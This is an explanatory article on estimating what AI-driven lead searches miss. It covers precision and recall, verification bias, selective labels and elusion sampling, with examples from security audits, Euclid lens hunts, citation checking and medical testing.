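# AI as a source of leads: estimating what it misses, and when later evidence is independent

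## How searching by AI lead works, and why its misses leave no trace

Searching by AI lead is a way of finding rare things in a body of material too large for people to read. An AI system goes through the material and picks out a small number of items that look promising, called leads. People check only the leads, a step called verification. Software companies look for security flaws this way, astronomers for unusual galaxies, lawyers for relevant documents, tax offices for returns to audit and police forces for suspects. An item that is what the searchers want, such as a working flaw or a relevant document, is a true case, whether or not anyone finds it.

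Searching by AI lead has four steps. Someone decides what material to search, the AI system scores or reads each item and proposes some as leads, one person or several people in turn verify each lead, and someone records the verdict. *Drishti* (2026), a paper on auditing the software of 5G phone networks, calls this "AI-first candidate generation paired with expert human triage". The finished record contains confirmed leads and false alarms, but no verdicts on the items the AI did not propose, because no later step examines them. A true case that the AI missed therefore can't be distinguished in the record from the other items it did not propose.

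Vulnerability discovery is the clearest example. Anthropic, an AI developer, uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software. Its public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic calls this share the "true positive rate" in the glossary of *About this dashboard* (2026). Statisticians usually use that term for the proportion of all real flaws that a search finds, which the dashboard does not report.

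In astronomy, the search for strong gravitational lenses works the same way on a larger scale. A strong lens is a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs or rings. Fewer than one in a thousand observed galaxies is a strong lens. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which five neural networks scored 68 million images from the Euclid space telescope. About 220,000 of the most promising images went to volunteers, and about 30,000 of those went on to experts, who graded 15,072 as definite or probable lenses.

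Auditors of scientific papers now look for references to works that do not exist, which language models readily invent. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that the company GPTZero audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and found 53 with fabricated citations. Another conference, ICLR 2026, ran an automated reference checker on its submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications.

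A detective with a frame of security video may use a face-recognition program to search a database of photographs. The program returns a ranked list of similar faces, and the detective compares the first few with the frame. If the right face ranks just below those few, nothing on the screen shows that the detective missed it.

### Precision, recall and the excluded pool

Suppose an AI system searches 1,000,000 items and proposes 1,000 leads, of which reviewers confirm 800. Let M be the number of true cases the AI did not propose. Every item falls into one of four cells.

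| | Proposed by the AI | Not proposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True case | 800 | M (misses) | 800 + M |
| Not a true case | 200 (false alarms) | 999,000 − M | 999,200 − M |
| Total | 1,000 (leads) | 999,000 (excluded pool) | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of leads that are true cases, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. A miss is a true case that the AI did not propose, and M is the number of misses. Recall is the share of all true cases that appear among the leads, 800 / (800 + M). The excluded pool is everything the AI searched and did not propose, and the elusion rate is the share of that pool that consists of true cases, M / 999,000. Prevalence is the share of everything searched that consists of true cases, (800 + M) / 1,000,000.

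The reviewers' work fills in only the "proposed" column, which is enough to calculate precision. Recall, elusion rate and prevalence all depend on M, the number of misses, and nobody has looked at the 999,000 items where M could be counted. Recall is 80% if M is 200 and 10% if M is 7,200, but the reviewers' files would be identical in either case. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) sets out the same table in general form and proves that labels on the leads alone cannot usefully bound the number of misses.

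The elusion rate is easy to misread. With 7,200 misses it is only 0.72%, which seems low, but the search has missed nine in ten true cases. When true cases are rare, the misses can be a tiny fraction of a very large excluded pool and still outnumber everything on the list of leads.

Two results are conditionally independent if, once the truth is fixed, one does not change the odds of the other. For two searchers, this means that among the true cases, the second is as likely to find what the first missed as what the first found. This condition fails easily. Suppose there are 200 true cases, 100 easy and 100 hard, and two searchers each find 90 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. Each has a recall of 50%, so if they were independent, they would have about 50 finds in common. But even if luck alone decides which easy cases each one finds, they will share about 82, nearly all of them easy.

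The lens search is a real example. In *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) added simulated lenses to the images that people inspected. Faint ones were much more likely to fail, both in the volunteers' two rounds and in the experts' grading, so the second and third looks recovered fewer faint lenses than independent looks would have.

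### Three places where true cases disappear

The table covers only what the AI searched and is based on the assumption that the reviewers' verdicts are correct. In addition to the cases the AI misses, real projects lose true cases that were outside the search or that reviewers wrongly rejected.

Some material never enters the search. Euclid's catalogues for the 2026 data release list about 900 million sources, and the lens hunters cut these to 68 million with simple rules on brightness and shape before running any network on the images. Most of what they removed was stars and galaxies too faint to show lensing, but such rules can also remove real lenses. In an earlier Euclid search, the team dropped a filter based on matches with the Gaia star catalogue after finding that it removed relatively nearby lenses. Software searches can exclude material too. *Mjolnir* (2026), a pipeline that looks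 for flaws in firmware and chip designs, uses a configuration file that specifies which files to search, for instance all source files of one type except those that another program generated. In the running example, a flaw in an excluded file would not be among the million items, so even a perfect recall figure would not count it.

The AI processes other true cases but misses them. In the earlier Euclid search, networks ranked about a million objects, and volunteers inspected the top 20,000. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* (2025) lists lens candidates that were found by other routes, some by luck. The networks had scored one of these, and the best rank any of them gave it was around 70,000th, which is high among a million objects but far below the cutoff for inspection.

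Finally, a reviewer may reject a lead that was true. Volunteers in the same search rejected two of the candidates on that list, one with an arc too faint to spot quickly and one well off the centre of its image. Anthropic acknowledges that its outside firms may sometimes mark a real flaw as false, or a false one as real. In the running example, if 40 of the 200 rejected leads were real, the AI's precision would be 84%, not the recorded 80%.

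When a lead is wrongly rejected, it leaves an entry that someone can reopen. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests how well cheaper AI models rediscover known software flaws, used AI reviewers instead of people for triage, in up to three rounds. It also scored 645 findings that the full procedure had rejected but lighter triage would have kept. Seventy of them strictly matched real flaws, and 28 more matched in part. The extra scoring cost about four dollars. Nobody can recheck the AI's misses this way, because they are not listed separately from the rest of the excluded pool.

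Lenses are lost at successive stages of the search, and the losses add up. Holloway and colleagues estimate that the 2026 search recovered 73% of the definite lenses, but only 34% of the definite and probable lenses combined. Thousands were lost in the volunteers' second round, where the threshold for sending an image to an expert was high because there were few experts. The team could estimate these losses because it had also sent volunteers 50,000 images drawn at random from the 68 million. Without those images, the catalogue would have contained much the same lenses, with no indication of how many were missing. The estimate cannot cover lenses among the 832 million sources that the first cut removed, because none of the random images came from those sources.

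### Why designers favour precision

Most systems rank or score every item, so a designer can choose to follow up more than 1,000 leads. A lower cut brings in more true cases but also more false ones. *The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* (2025) reports figures close in scale to the running example. Of the million objects in the earlier Euclid search, the 1,000 that the best network ranked highest contained 163 definite or probable lenses. A deeper search with all five networks and human inspection found 497, of which 406 were in that network's top 20,000. So a cut at 1,000 gives a precision of 16% and a recall of 33%, and a cut at 20,000 gives 2% and 82%. The recall figures are too high, because the deeper search was itself incomplete. Still, the lower cut requires checking twenty times as many objects to find about two and a half times as many lenses.

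People have to do that checking, and there are seldom enough of them. Anthropic describes human triage as the step that limits how many flaws it can report. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the volunteers who maintain open-source software faced a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports, and that some had asked Anthropic to slow down even its genuine ones. *Chai* (2026), which describes a system that looks for misused cryptography, calls a final human check an ethical duty to those maintainers. The system's last stage filters the findings so that the researcher sees only well-supported ones. The lens hunters also raised their threshold to reduce the load on later stages. Their earlier search had sent forward any image that the volunteers' votes scored above one in 100,000. In 2026 they raised that to one in 100, knowing that they would miss some lenses as a result.

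There is also an argument that precision protects recall in practice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automated code reviewer at OpenAI for which they accepted "modestly reduced recall in exchange for high signal quality and developer trust". Developers bypass a noisy tool, and a tool that nobody uses finds nothing. The team wanted findings that score well on this sum:

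P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This rule is hard to fault for deciding whether to show a developer a finding the model has already made, but it doesn't account for bugs the model never noticed. Complaints push in the same direction as the formula, because developers can complain about a false alarm that wasted their afternoon but have no reason yet to complain about a bug that went unnoticed.

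HALLMARK shows how far a sensible preference for precision can go. Kim and colleagues assembled 2,526 bibliography entries, some genuine and some fabricated in 14 different ways, and ran thirteen independent checkers on them: a simple lookup of document identifiers and twelve language models. For each they measured recall and the false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine entries that a checker wrongly flags. Neither number depends on how common fabrications are. Precision does:

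precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Kim and colleagues treat 2% as a realistic share of citations that are fabricated. For 10,000 citations, 200 of them fabricated, their measured rates give roughly the following results.

| Checker | Fabrications caught | Fabrications missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 105 | 490 | 16.3% |
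| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 183 | 17 | 1,578 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 167 | 33 | 4,028 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 182 | 18 | 6,880 | 2.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best precision of the thirteen checkers, but five in six of its flags are false alarms, and it misses more than half of the fabrications. (Kim and colleagues' own tool reaches about 25% precision, but they leave it out of the ranking because they developed it alongside the test.) A conference that picks its checker by precision will choose Gemini and see fewer false alarms than with any other checker in the table, but the 105 fabricated references that Gemini misses will go into print.

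Kim and colleagues recommend choosing between precision and recall based on how common fabrications are, how much harm a missed fabrication does relative to a false alarm, and how much reviewers can handle. Where fabrications are rare and reviewers few, they would choose a checker with a low false-positive rate. They prefer high recall where a miss does far more harm than an extra flag, or where a later round of human review will catch the false alarms. The extra flags are also easier to justify when fabrications are common.

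This is good advice, but a conference can follow it only if it knows roughly what it is missing. Kim and colleagues could fill in the "missed" column because they knew which entries were fabricated before they ran the checkers. A conference that runs Gemini on real submissions gets 585 flags but can't fill in that column. Published audits provide only a rough basis for even the 2% estimate, since GPTZero's 53 papers are only the ones its audit caught.

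## What checked leads can and cannot show: the statistical theory

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no analysis of flagged items, such as a conference's 585 flagged citations, can reveal how many fabrications were missed, however many leads people check and however carefully.

### Two worlds with the same leads

The running example has a million items, of which 1,000 are leads and 999,000 are in the excluded pool. A procedure could use everything the search produces (the items, the AI's score for each one, and the reviewers' verdicts on the leads) to calculate an upper limit on the number of misses. We call the procedure valid if its limit is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the truth about the items.

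Suppose world A is the actual world, and world B has the same leads but every item in its excluded pool is a true case. The items look the same in both worlds, the AI gives them the same scores and the reviewers reach the same verdicts, so the procedure gets the same input and returns the same limit. World B has 999,000 misses, so a valid procedure must return a limit of at least 999,000 there at least 95% of the time. It must then do the same in world A, however many misses A has. The only safe limit is therefore the size of the excluded pool, which the searchers knew before anyone checked a lead.

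The argument also works with pairs of worlds less absurd than World B, where every citation the checker passed over is a fabrication. One such pair is the two cases from earlier, one with 200 misses and the other with 7,200. The leads are the same in both, and a procedure that reports "at most 500 misses" is wrong in the second. Ruling out the second case requires outside knowledge, such as earlier searches or a physical theory of how many lenses the sky should contain. That knowledge may be good, but the resulting recall figure is only as good as the knowledge behind it, and checking the leads again won't improve it.

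### The price of ruling out misses

So someone has to look in the excluded pool, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also work out how much looking this takes. Suppose auditors want to certify that a pool of N0 items contains fewer than m misses. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance that they issue the certificate when there are m misses or more, and β the highest acceptable chance that they fail to issue it when there are none. Then, for a pool that really has no misses, the auditors must inspect on average at least

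(1 − β − δ) × N0 / m

items from the pool.

The proof again compares two scenarios. In the first, the pool has no misses, and we suppose the auditors inspect T items, find nothing and issue the certificate. In the second, m true cases are hidden at random places in the pool, and the auditors run the same audit. The chance that they find at least one of these cases is at most m × T / N0. If they find none, they see exactly what they saw in the first scenario and issue the same certificate, which is now false. False certificates are rare only if m × T / N0 is fairly close to 1, so T must be on the order of N0/m.

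The theorem also covers auditors who choose each item based on what they have found so far. In a pool without misses, every inspection gives the same result, so earlier results can't help them choose the next item. Starting just below the AI's cutoff and working down is a sensible way to find misses if the scores are any good. But finding none near the cutoff doesn't rule out misses further down, such as the Euclid lens that no network ranked above about 70,000th.

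Plain random sampling comes within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. If the auditors draw about (N0/m) × ln(1/δ) items at random and none is a true case, they can issue the certificate. In the running example, guaranteeing 80% recall means ruling out 200 or more misses. With both error rates at 5%, any audit must average at least about 4,500 inspections, and a random sample of about 14,900 is enough if it contains no true cases. By comparison, the reviewers checked only 1,000 leads. To guarantee about 98% recall, the auditors would have to rule out 20 or more misses, and both the minimum average and the random sample size would rise roughly tenfold.

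Loose certificates are tempting because a larger m requires checking fewer items, but they can guarantee little recall even when the certified percentage looks small. Suppose a company certifies that its misses make up at most 0.5% of everything it searched. In the running example, a random sample of about 600 items with no true case among them would support that claim. But 0.5% of a million items is 5,000, and the search confirmed only 800 true cases, so the guaranteed recall is 800 out of 5,800, or 14%.

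Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a simpler case. At a prevalence of 1%, a million items contain 10,000 true cases, so a limit of 0.5% allows half of them to be misses and guarantees a recall of only 50%. In general,

recall ≥ 1 − (limit on misses as a share of everything) / prevalence

and anyone who wants to turn such a limit into a statement about recall therefore also needs a lower limit on prevalence. The absolute figure is still useful to a legal team that cares about how much relevant material it left behind. People who screen medical studies for a review usually want the share they found.

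### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical statisticians have studied a milder form of this problem for decades. Every patient gets a screening test, but only some get the definitive examination, such as a biopsy, and those who test positive get it more often. If researchers compute the test's accuracy from only the patients who had that examination, the resulting verification bias inflates the test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall.

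In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Cancers per biopsy | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7% | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 50 |
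| Total | 500 | 115 | 55 | | 117 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan picked up 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones, so most of the cancers that the scan missed were not counted. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. This gives the figures in the last column and a corrected sensitivity of 67 out of 117, or 57%.

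This bias is most extreme when people check only the AI's leads. Nobody verifies anything in the excluded pool, so recall computed from verified items alone is 800 out of 800, or 100%, as it would be for any search that found at least one true item. The correction can't fix this, because the "normal" row would have no biopsies and its rate would be zero divided by zero.

The same habit is common among researchers who use algorithms to pick out patients from health records. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) notes that investigators often review every patient the algorithm flags and few or none of the rest, then leave sensitivity out or estimate it from a small convenience sample. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 medical studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had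 verification bias that the researchers had not recognised.

Checking only a few negatives makes the correction possible but not reliable. Cronin and Vickers vary the number of cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 57% with five cancers, 77% with two, 87% with one, and 100% with none. A single patient out of 500 can change the corrected sensitivity by ten percentage points or more. They also found a published example, a 2004 study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the women who had the definitive examination was a missed case. They calculate that one missed case among those women would have lowered the figure to 70%.

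### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers came to the problem by asking whether algorithms could make better decisions than people. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have failed to return. The judges' past decisions therefore determine which outcomes researchers can observe, and the defendants with known outcomes aren't a random sample of all defendants.

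The gap is one-sided. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) gives an example from his own work on small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there were no such records when the officers had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because no loan was made.

A team that replaces one AI searcher with another faces the same gap, because it has verdicts only on the old system's leads. If the new system proposes a subset of those leads, the team can count how many true cases it keeps and how many false alarms it drops. But the team has no verdicts on new leads, so a test on the archive would give the new system no credit for finding the old system's misses, even if it found them all. The best possible score would go to a system that repeated the old system's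 confirmed leads and proposed nothing else.

Even the ranking of two systems can depend entirely on the hidden cases. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) imagines a population in which only a quarter of the cases have recorded outcomes, half of them "yes" and half "no". A predictor that always answers "no" and one that always answers "yes" do equally well on the recorded cases. With the same records, the first is far better over the whole population if every hidden outcome is "no", and the second is far better if every hidden outcome is "yes".

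Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, contraction, relies on the fact that some judges release more people than others. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, removes those the algorithm ranks as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares how many of the remaining defendants fail to appear with how many of those the stricter judge released do. This works even if judges rely on unrecorded information. But it can only assess release rates up to the most lenient judge's, and it gives no information about defendants whom even that judge would have detained. In a lead search, the lowest cutoff anyone has used corresponds to the most lenient judge, and everything below it remains unknown.

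*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment in which people make every decision but receive AI recommendations only for randomly chosen cases. D'Amour shows that this is enough to measure the difference between people with AI help and people without it. The experiment can still only bound the performance of an AI deciding alone. With a single group of human decisions to compare against, the width of the bounds is proportional to the share of cases that people refused and the AI would have approved.

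### Assumptions that might replace looking

The impossibility result applies to procedures that must be right whatever the truth is. An analyst who assumes something about the excluded pool can estimate recall from the leads alone, or from the leads and a few incidental verdicts. Three assumptions are common, and each has a drawback.

#### Verification is random, given what is on record

The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that, among items with the same recorded features, those that people verified are true cases as often as those they didn't. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". If it holds, an analyst can take whatever verdicts exist on excluded items and weight them to represent the whole pool, even without a planned sample.

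When people verify only the leads, the assumption holds, because the AI's score alone decides which items they check and the score is on record. But the correction also needs what statisticians call overlap, which means that every kind of item must have some chance of being verified. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires both conditions before it gives point estimates. A hard cutoff violates overlap because low-scoring items are never checked, so the correction has no verdicts on them to weight up.

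Stray verdicts restore some overlap, but they usually violate the assumption that checked items are typical of items with the same score. Suppose a user reports a crash, so a developer opens a source file that the AI passed over. The AI didn't record crash reports among its features, and files with them are more likely to contain flaws than other files with the same score. If an analyst treats these files as typical, the estimate of misses will be too high. It will be too low if the developer mostly opened short, simple files.

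Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, show how much a sensitivity estimate can depend on what is assumed about unverified patients. In their data, 2,688 patients had a heart scan, but only 471 of them had an angiogram, the definitive test. The scan's sensitivity is 97.5% when computed from those 471 patients. The Begg–Greenes correction lowers it to 81.9%, and a model in which a patient's chance of verification may depend on the disease itself gives 71.2%. By that model, about 30% of patients with a normal scan had the disease, compared with 11% of the verified patients with a normal scan. We can't tell from the angiograms alone which assumption is right, because the assumptions differ about the 2,217 patients who never had one.

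#### Confirmed cases are a random draw from all true cases

Positive-unlabelled learning is a branch of machine learning that works with data in which some true cases are labelled and everything else is a mixture of true and false cases. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives the example of a medical study whose "healthy" group includes people with an undiagnosed disease. The standard assumption is that labelled cases are "selected completely at random", meaning they have the same mix of features as the unlabelled true cases.

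If confirmed leads met this condition, we could use them to estimate the search's recall, the share of true cases it found. Suppose one recognisable kind of item is always a true case, such as a galaxy with an unmistakable full ring. If the material contains 100 of these and 90 are among the confirmed leads, the search found 90% of that kind. The condition implies that it also found 90% of every other kind, so its recall is 90%. More general methods treat the excluded pool as a mixture of items that resemble the confirmed cases and items that don't, and estimate the proportion of each.

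But an AI searcher picks the cases that look most like true ones, rather than picking true cases at random. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that true cases found by reviewing leads are not a sample of all true cases. In the earlier example, a searcher finds 90 of 100 easy cases and 10 of 100 hard ones. The recognisable kind will almost certainly be the easy one. The method will then give a recall of 90% when the real figure is 50%. The faint lenses in the Euclid search are a real example of this.

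Diagnosis has the same problem. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* points out that whether sick people see a doctor depends on how much money they have and how severe their symptoms are. People with a diagnosis are therefore richer and sicker than people with the disease in general.

*PUe* (2026) accepts that real sets of labelled cases are often biased and makes a weaker assumption, "selected at random", that the chance of a true case getting a label can depend on its features. An analyst can then give more weight to confirmed cases of kinds that rarely get a label, but only if they know the chance of a label for each kind. In a lead search, that chance is the recall for that kind, so the analyst has many unknown recalls to estimate instead of one. Weighting also cannot correct for a kind of case that the AI never finds.

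#### The AI's scores are calibrated

Scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that one in a hundred items scored at 1% is a true case. With calibrated scores, an analyst can estimate the misses by adding up the scores of all the excluded items. If the 999,000 excluded items have an average score of 0.02%, the estimate is about 200 misses and 80% recall.

Checked leads can test calibration only above the cutoff. If 80% of the leads with scores around 80% turn out to be true cases, that is good evidence about scores near 80% but weak evidence about scores near zero. Tiny errors near zero matter because almost the whole pool lies there. If the true frequency in the pool is 0.72% instead of 0.02%, there are 7,200 misses instead of 200.

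Scores can even be perfect for the cases people check and misleading for the rest. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, illustrate this with electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained three models to predict from ECGs which patients would need a stent or bypass, using patients who had had an invasive heart examination. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it. The models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 among examined patients, but between 0.38 and 0.48 among patients who had had no heart testing, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

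Schubert and colleagues trace the reversal to doctors' reasons for testing. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the invasive examination only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, worries the doctor. So among examined patients, a normal ECG often goes with a form of heart disease that an ECG can't show, and a model trained on those patients learns to treat normal ECGs as a warning sign, even though they are reassuring in everyone else. In a simulation, they gave the model the exact probabilities of disease among tested patients, but its ranking of untested patients still got worse once testing became strongly selective.

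The real-data comparison is weakened by a change of outcome. Untested patients have no examination results, so Schubert and colleagues had to judge the models by deaths and other serious heart events within 30 days instead of by the need for a stent. This probably explains some of the drop, but probably not all of it, because models trained only on forms of the disease that ECGs do show scored between 0.68 and 0.71 on untested patients. The same selection problem could affect a tax office that trains a model on past audits. If inspectors opened some ordinary-looking returns only because of a tip-off, those returns will contain more fraud than ordinary-looking returns in general, and a model trained on them will score ordinary-looking returns too high.

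#### Declaring a limit

An analyst can also assume less and accept a range. Mansouri requires the analyst to declare a number, Γ, and assumes that the odds that a hidden case is true are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for observed cases with the same features. If half of the observed cases of some kind are true and Γ is 2, between a third and two-thirds of the hidden cases of that kind are true.

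A declared limit also makes it possible to choose which hidden cases to look up. In an experiment on loan records with known repayments, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and then revealed about 16% of them. Revealing the cases that mattered most removed a median of 61% of the remaining uncertainty about a model's large errors, compared with 16% for cases revealed at random. Without such a limit, the N0/m bound means that careful targeting can do little better than a random sample.

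The method still needs some overlap, so it can't be applied directly to a search with a hard cutoff. The observed cases can't determine Γ, because they are compatible with any value of it. Mansouri says the value should be based on knowledge of the field or on additional outcomes. For a lead search, the most direct way to get additional outcomes is to check items the AI passed over.

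## Random samples of what the AI passed over

The most direct way to check the items the AI passed over is to have people label a random sample of them. Lawyers do this after software has searched documents for a court case, and they call it an elusion test because it looks for relevant documents that eluded the search. The elusion rate is the share of true cases among all the items passed over. The share in the sample is an unbiased estimate of it, whatever the AI's reasons for passing items over. The auditors don't have to assume that the AI's scores are calibrated or that the confirmed cases are typical, but they need a lot of labels.

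### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditors draw n items and find no true case among them. The pool may still contain some. If a share p of the pool consists of true cases, a single draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and all n draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. To get a limit on p, the auditors choose a small error rate α, usually 5%, and find the p at which a clean sample would be that unlikely:

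(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

When α is 5%, the limit is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. If the elusion rate were above this limit, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time.

In the running example, reviewers confirmed 800 leads and the excluded pool holds 999,000 items. Multiplying the limit by 999,000 gives the largest number of misses consistent with a clean sample, and that number determines the lowest possible recall.

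| Draws, none a true case | Misses still possible | Recall at least |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,926 | 7.5% |
| 3,000 | 997 | 44.5% |
| 15,000 | 199 | 80% |
| 71,000 | 42 | 95% |

Checking three times as many excluded items as there were leads, and finding no misses, still guarantees a recall of only 44.5%. The formula treats each draw as independent, so it slightly overstates the number of checks needed when auditors never draw the same item twice. An exact calculation for a finite pool reduces the 71,000 to about 67,000.

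A search can be good even when the guarantee is low. If there are 200 misses and recall is 80%, a sample of 3,000 contains 0.6 misses on average and none 55% of the time. With 7,200 misses and a recall of 10%, the same sample would contain about 22 and would almost never contain none. So 3,000 labels are enough to distinguish a good search from a terrible one, but not from a mediocre one.

Finding even one or two true cases weakens the guarantee considerably. If 3,000 draws include one true case, the limit rises to about 1,580 misses and the guaranteed recall falls to 34%. If they include two, the limit rises to about 2,100 and the recall falls to 28%. The textbook margin of error doesn't work for a sample with no true cases, because it is zero when the estimated share is zero. Tang and colleagues, in their method for checking health-record algorithms, switch to an exact limit if a plain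 random sample turns up no missed patients.

Auditors can also sample from everything the AI searched, as the Euclid team did with its 50,000 random images. This adds almost no labeling when the AI flags a tiny part of the material, but it is wasteful when the AI flags most of it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate that if the AI flags 80%, sampling from everything takes about five times as many labels as sampling only the excluded pool.

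### Estimating recall from two samples

The table relies on people having checked every lead, so that the 800 is a known number. Where the list of leads is too long for that, the auditors need a second random sample, from the leads themselves. The excluded-pool sample gives an upper limit on the misses, the sample of leads gives a lower limit on the true cases found, and together they give

recall ≥ (lower limit on cases found) / (lower limit on cases found + upper limit on misses)

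Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a program flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. The auditors label 300 of the other 70,000 and find nothing relevant, which implies at most 853 misses. They also label 500 flagged sentences and find 100 relevant, which implies at least 4,983 relevant sentences among the 30,000. Recall is then at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85%. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95% confidence.

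This takes only 800 labels because relevant sentences are common and the excluded pool is fairly small. The result is still fragile, because one relevant sentence among the 300 excluded ones would have lowered the guaranteed recall to 79%, and two would have lowered it to 75%.

### Why the labels that improve a search can't certify it

An elusion test is valid only for a search that was fixed before anyone saw the labels. Suppose auditors find two misses in 3,000 draws, and engineers then adjust the AI until it proposes both. The 3,000 items now contain no misses because the engineers knew which two to fix. Treating them as a new random sample with no misses would cut the limit from about 2,100 misses to 997, even if the AI still misses every other case it missed before.

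Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require fresh labels after any change that the audit prompted, even if the engineers learned only that the search had failed, because knowing that can affect the next version. The old labels are still useful for improving the AI.

Auditors can choose between several cutoffs if they list them in advance. Certifying an elusion rate below 1% takes 299 clean draws for one cutoff, but 528 for each of ten cutoffs, because all ten limits have to hold at once. If the target is also fixed in advance, auditors can avoid the extra draws by testing the longest list of leads first, then shorter and shorter ones, and stopping at the first failure. They keep the shortest list that passed. Shortening a list can only add misses, so they can certify a list falsely only if they wrongly pass the first one that is too short.

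### Spending fewer labels

Most of the excluded pool is obviously irrelevant, and random sampling spends most of its labels there. Stratified sampling uses the AI's scores to avoid some of this. The auditors divide the pool into groups by score, called strata, draw a random sample from each, and weight each group's result by its size. They can then sample more heavily just below the cutoff, where misses are more likely, without biasing the estimate. For a fixed number of labels, the estimate is most precise when each group's share of the labels is proportional to

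(number of items in the group) × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of true cases in that group. Nobody knows p beforehand, so auditors usually estimate it from a small pilot sample.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose this method for auditing social media platforms. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. To show what a company could do with that freedom, they built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million news-site comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter correctly classified nearly 95% of the comments, because most were harmless, but it caught only a third of the toxic ones. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead.

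Recall takes the most labels to estimate. To estimate the share of violations among visible posts to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, a platform must label about 9,500 randomly chosen posts if one in a hundred is a violation, and about 96,000 if one in a thousand is. In simulations on the news-site comments, where 4.1% of the comments the filter left up were toxic, the best version of stratified sampling halved the number of labels needed and the worst versions did not reduce it.

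Wei and colleagues then tried the method on comments from six Reddit forums, looking for personal attacks that moderators had left up. They sorted each forum's comments into eight groups by a classifier's score and labelled 50 from each group. They calculated that the method required 15% to 42% less labelling than random sampling, although they had trained the classifier on a different forum. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias its estimates, because people label every sampled comment. The estimated recall was 10% on the politics forum and 84% on the legal advice forum. Both figures are upper limits, because Wei and colleagues lacked a complete record of the removed comments and assumed that every removal was correct.

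Tang and colleagues are more cautious about trusting the scores. Their method starts with a random pilot sample of the patients the algorithm did not flag, who have already been grouped by predicted risk. The investigators use the pilot to estimate how many missed cases each group contains. A group with none in the pilot still gets some of the later reviews, because the method adds half a case to every group's count. The investigators switch from random sampling to sampling by risk only if the expected gain in precision passes a threshold they set beforehand. In the simulations, that threshold was a variance reduction of about 9%.

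In those simulations, sampling by risk gave smaller errors and narrower intervals when the missed patients were concentrated in certain risk groups, but it helped little when the risk score was a weak predictor. The method suits cohorts of a few thousand patients. For example, Tang and colleagues applied it to an algorithm that detects the return of breast cancer, in a cohort of 3,336. They planned to review 125 to 175 charts of patients the algorithm had not flagged.

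#### When misses are far from the cutoff

A pilot is much less useful when misses are very rare. In the running example with 200 misses, a pilot of 1,000 items would contain no misses about four times in five, so it couldn't show which groups to concentrate on. The auditors would then have to rely on the AI's scores, which they are trying to test.

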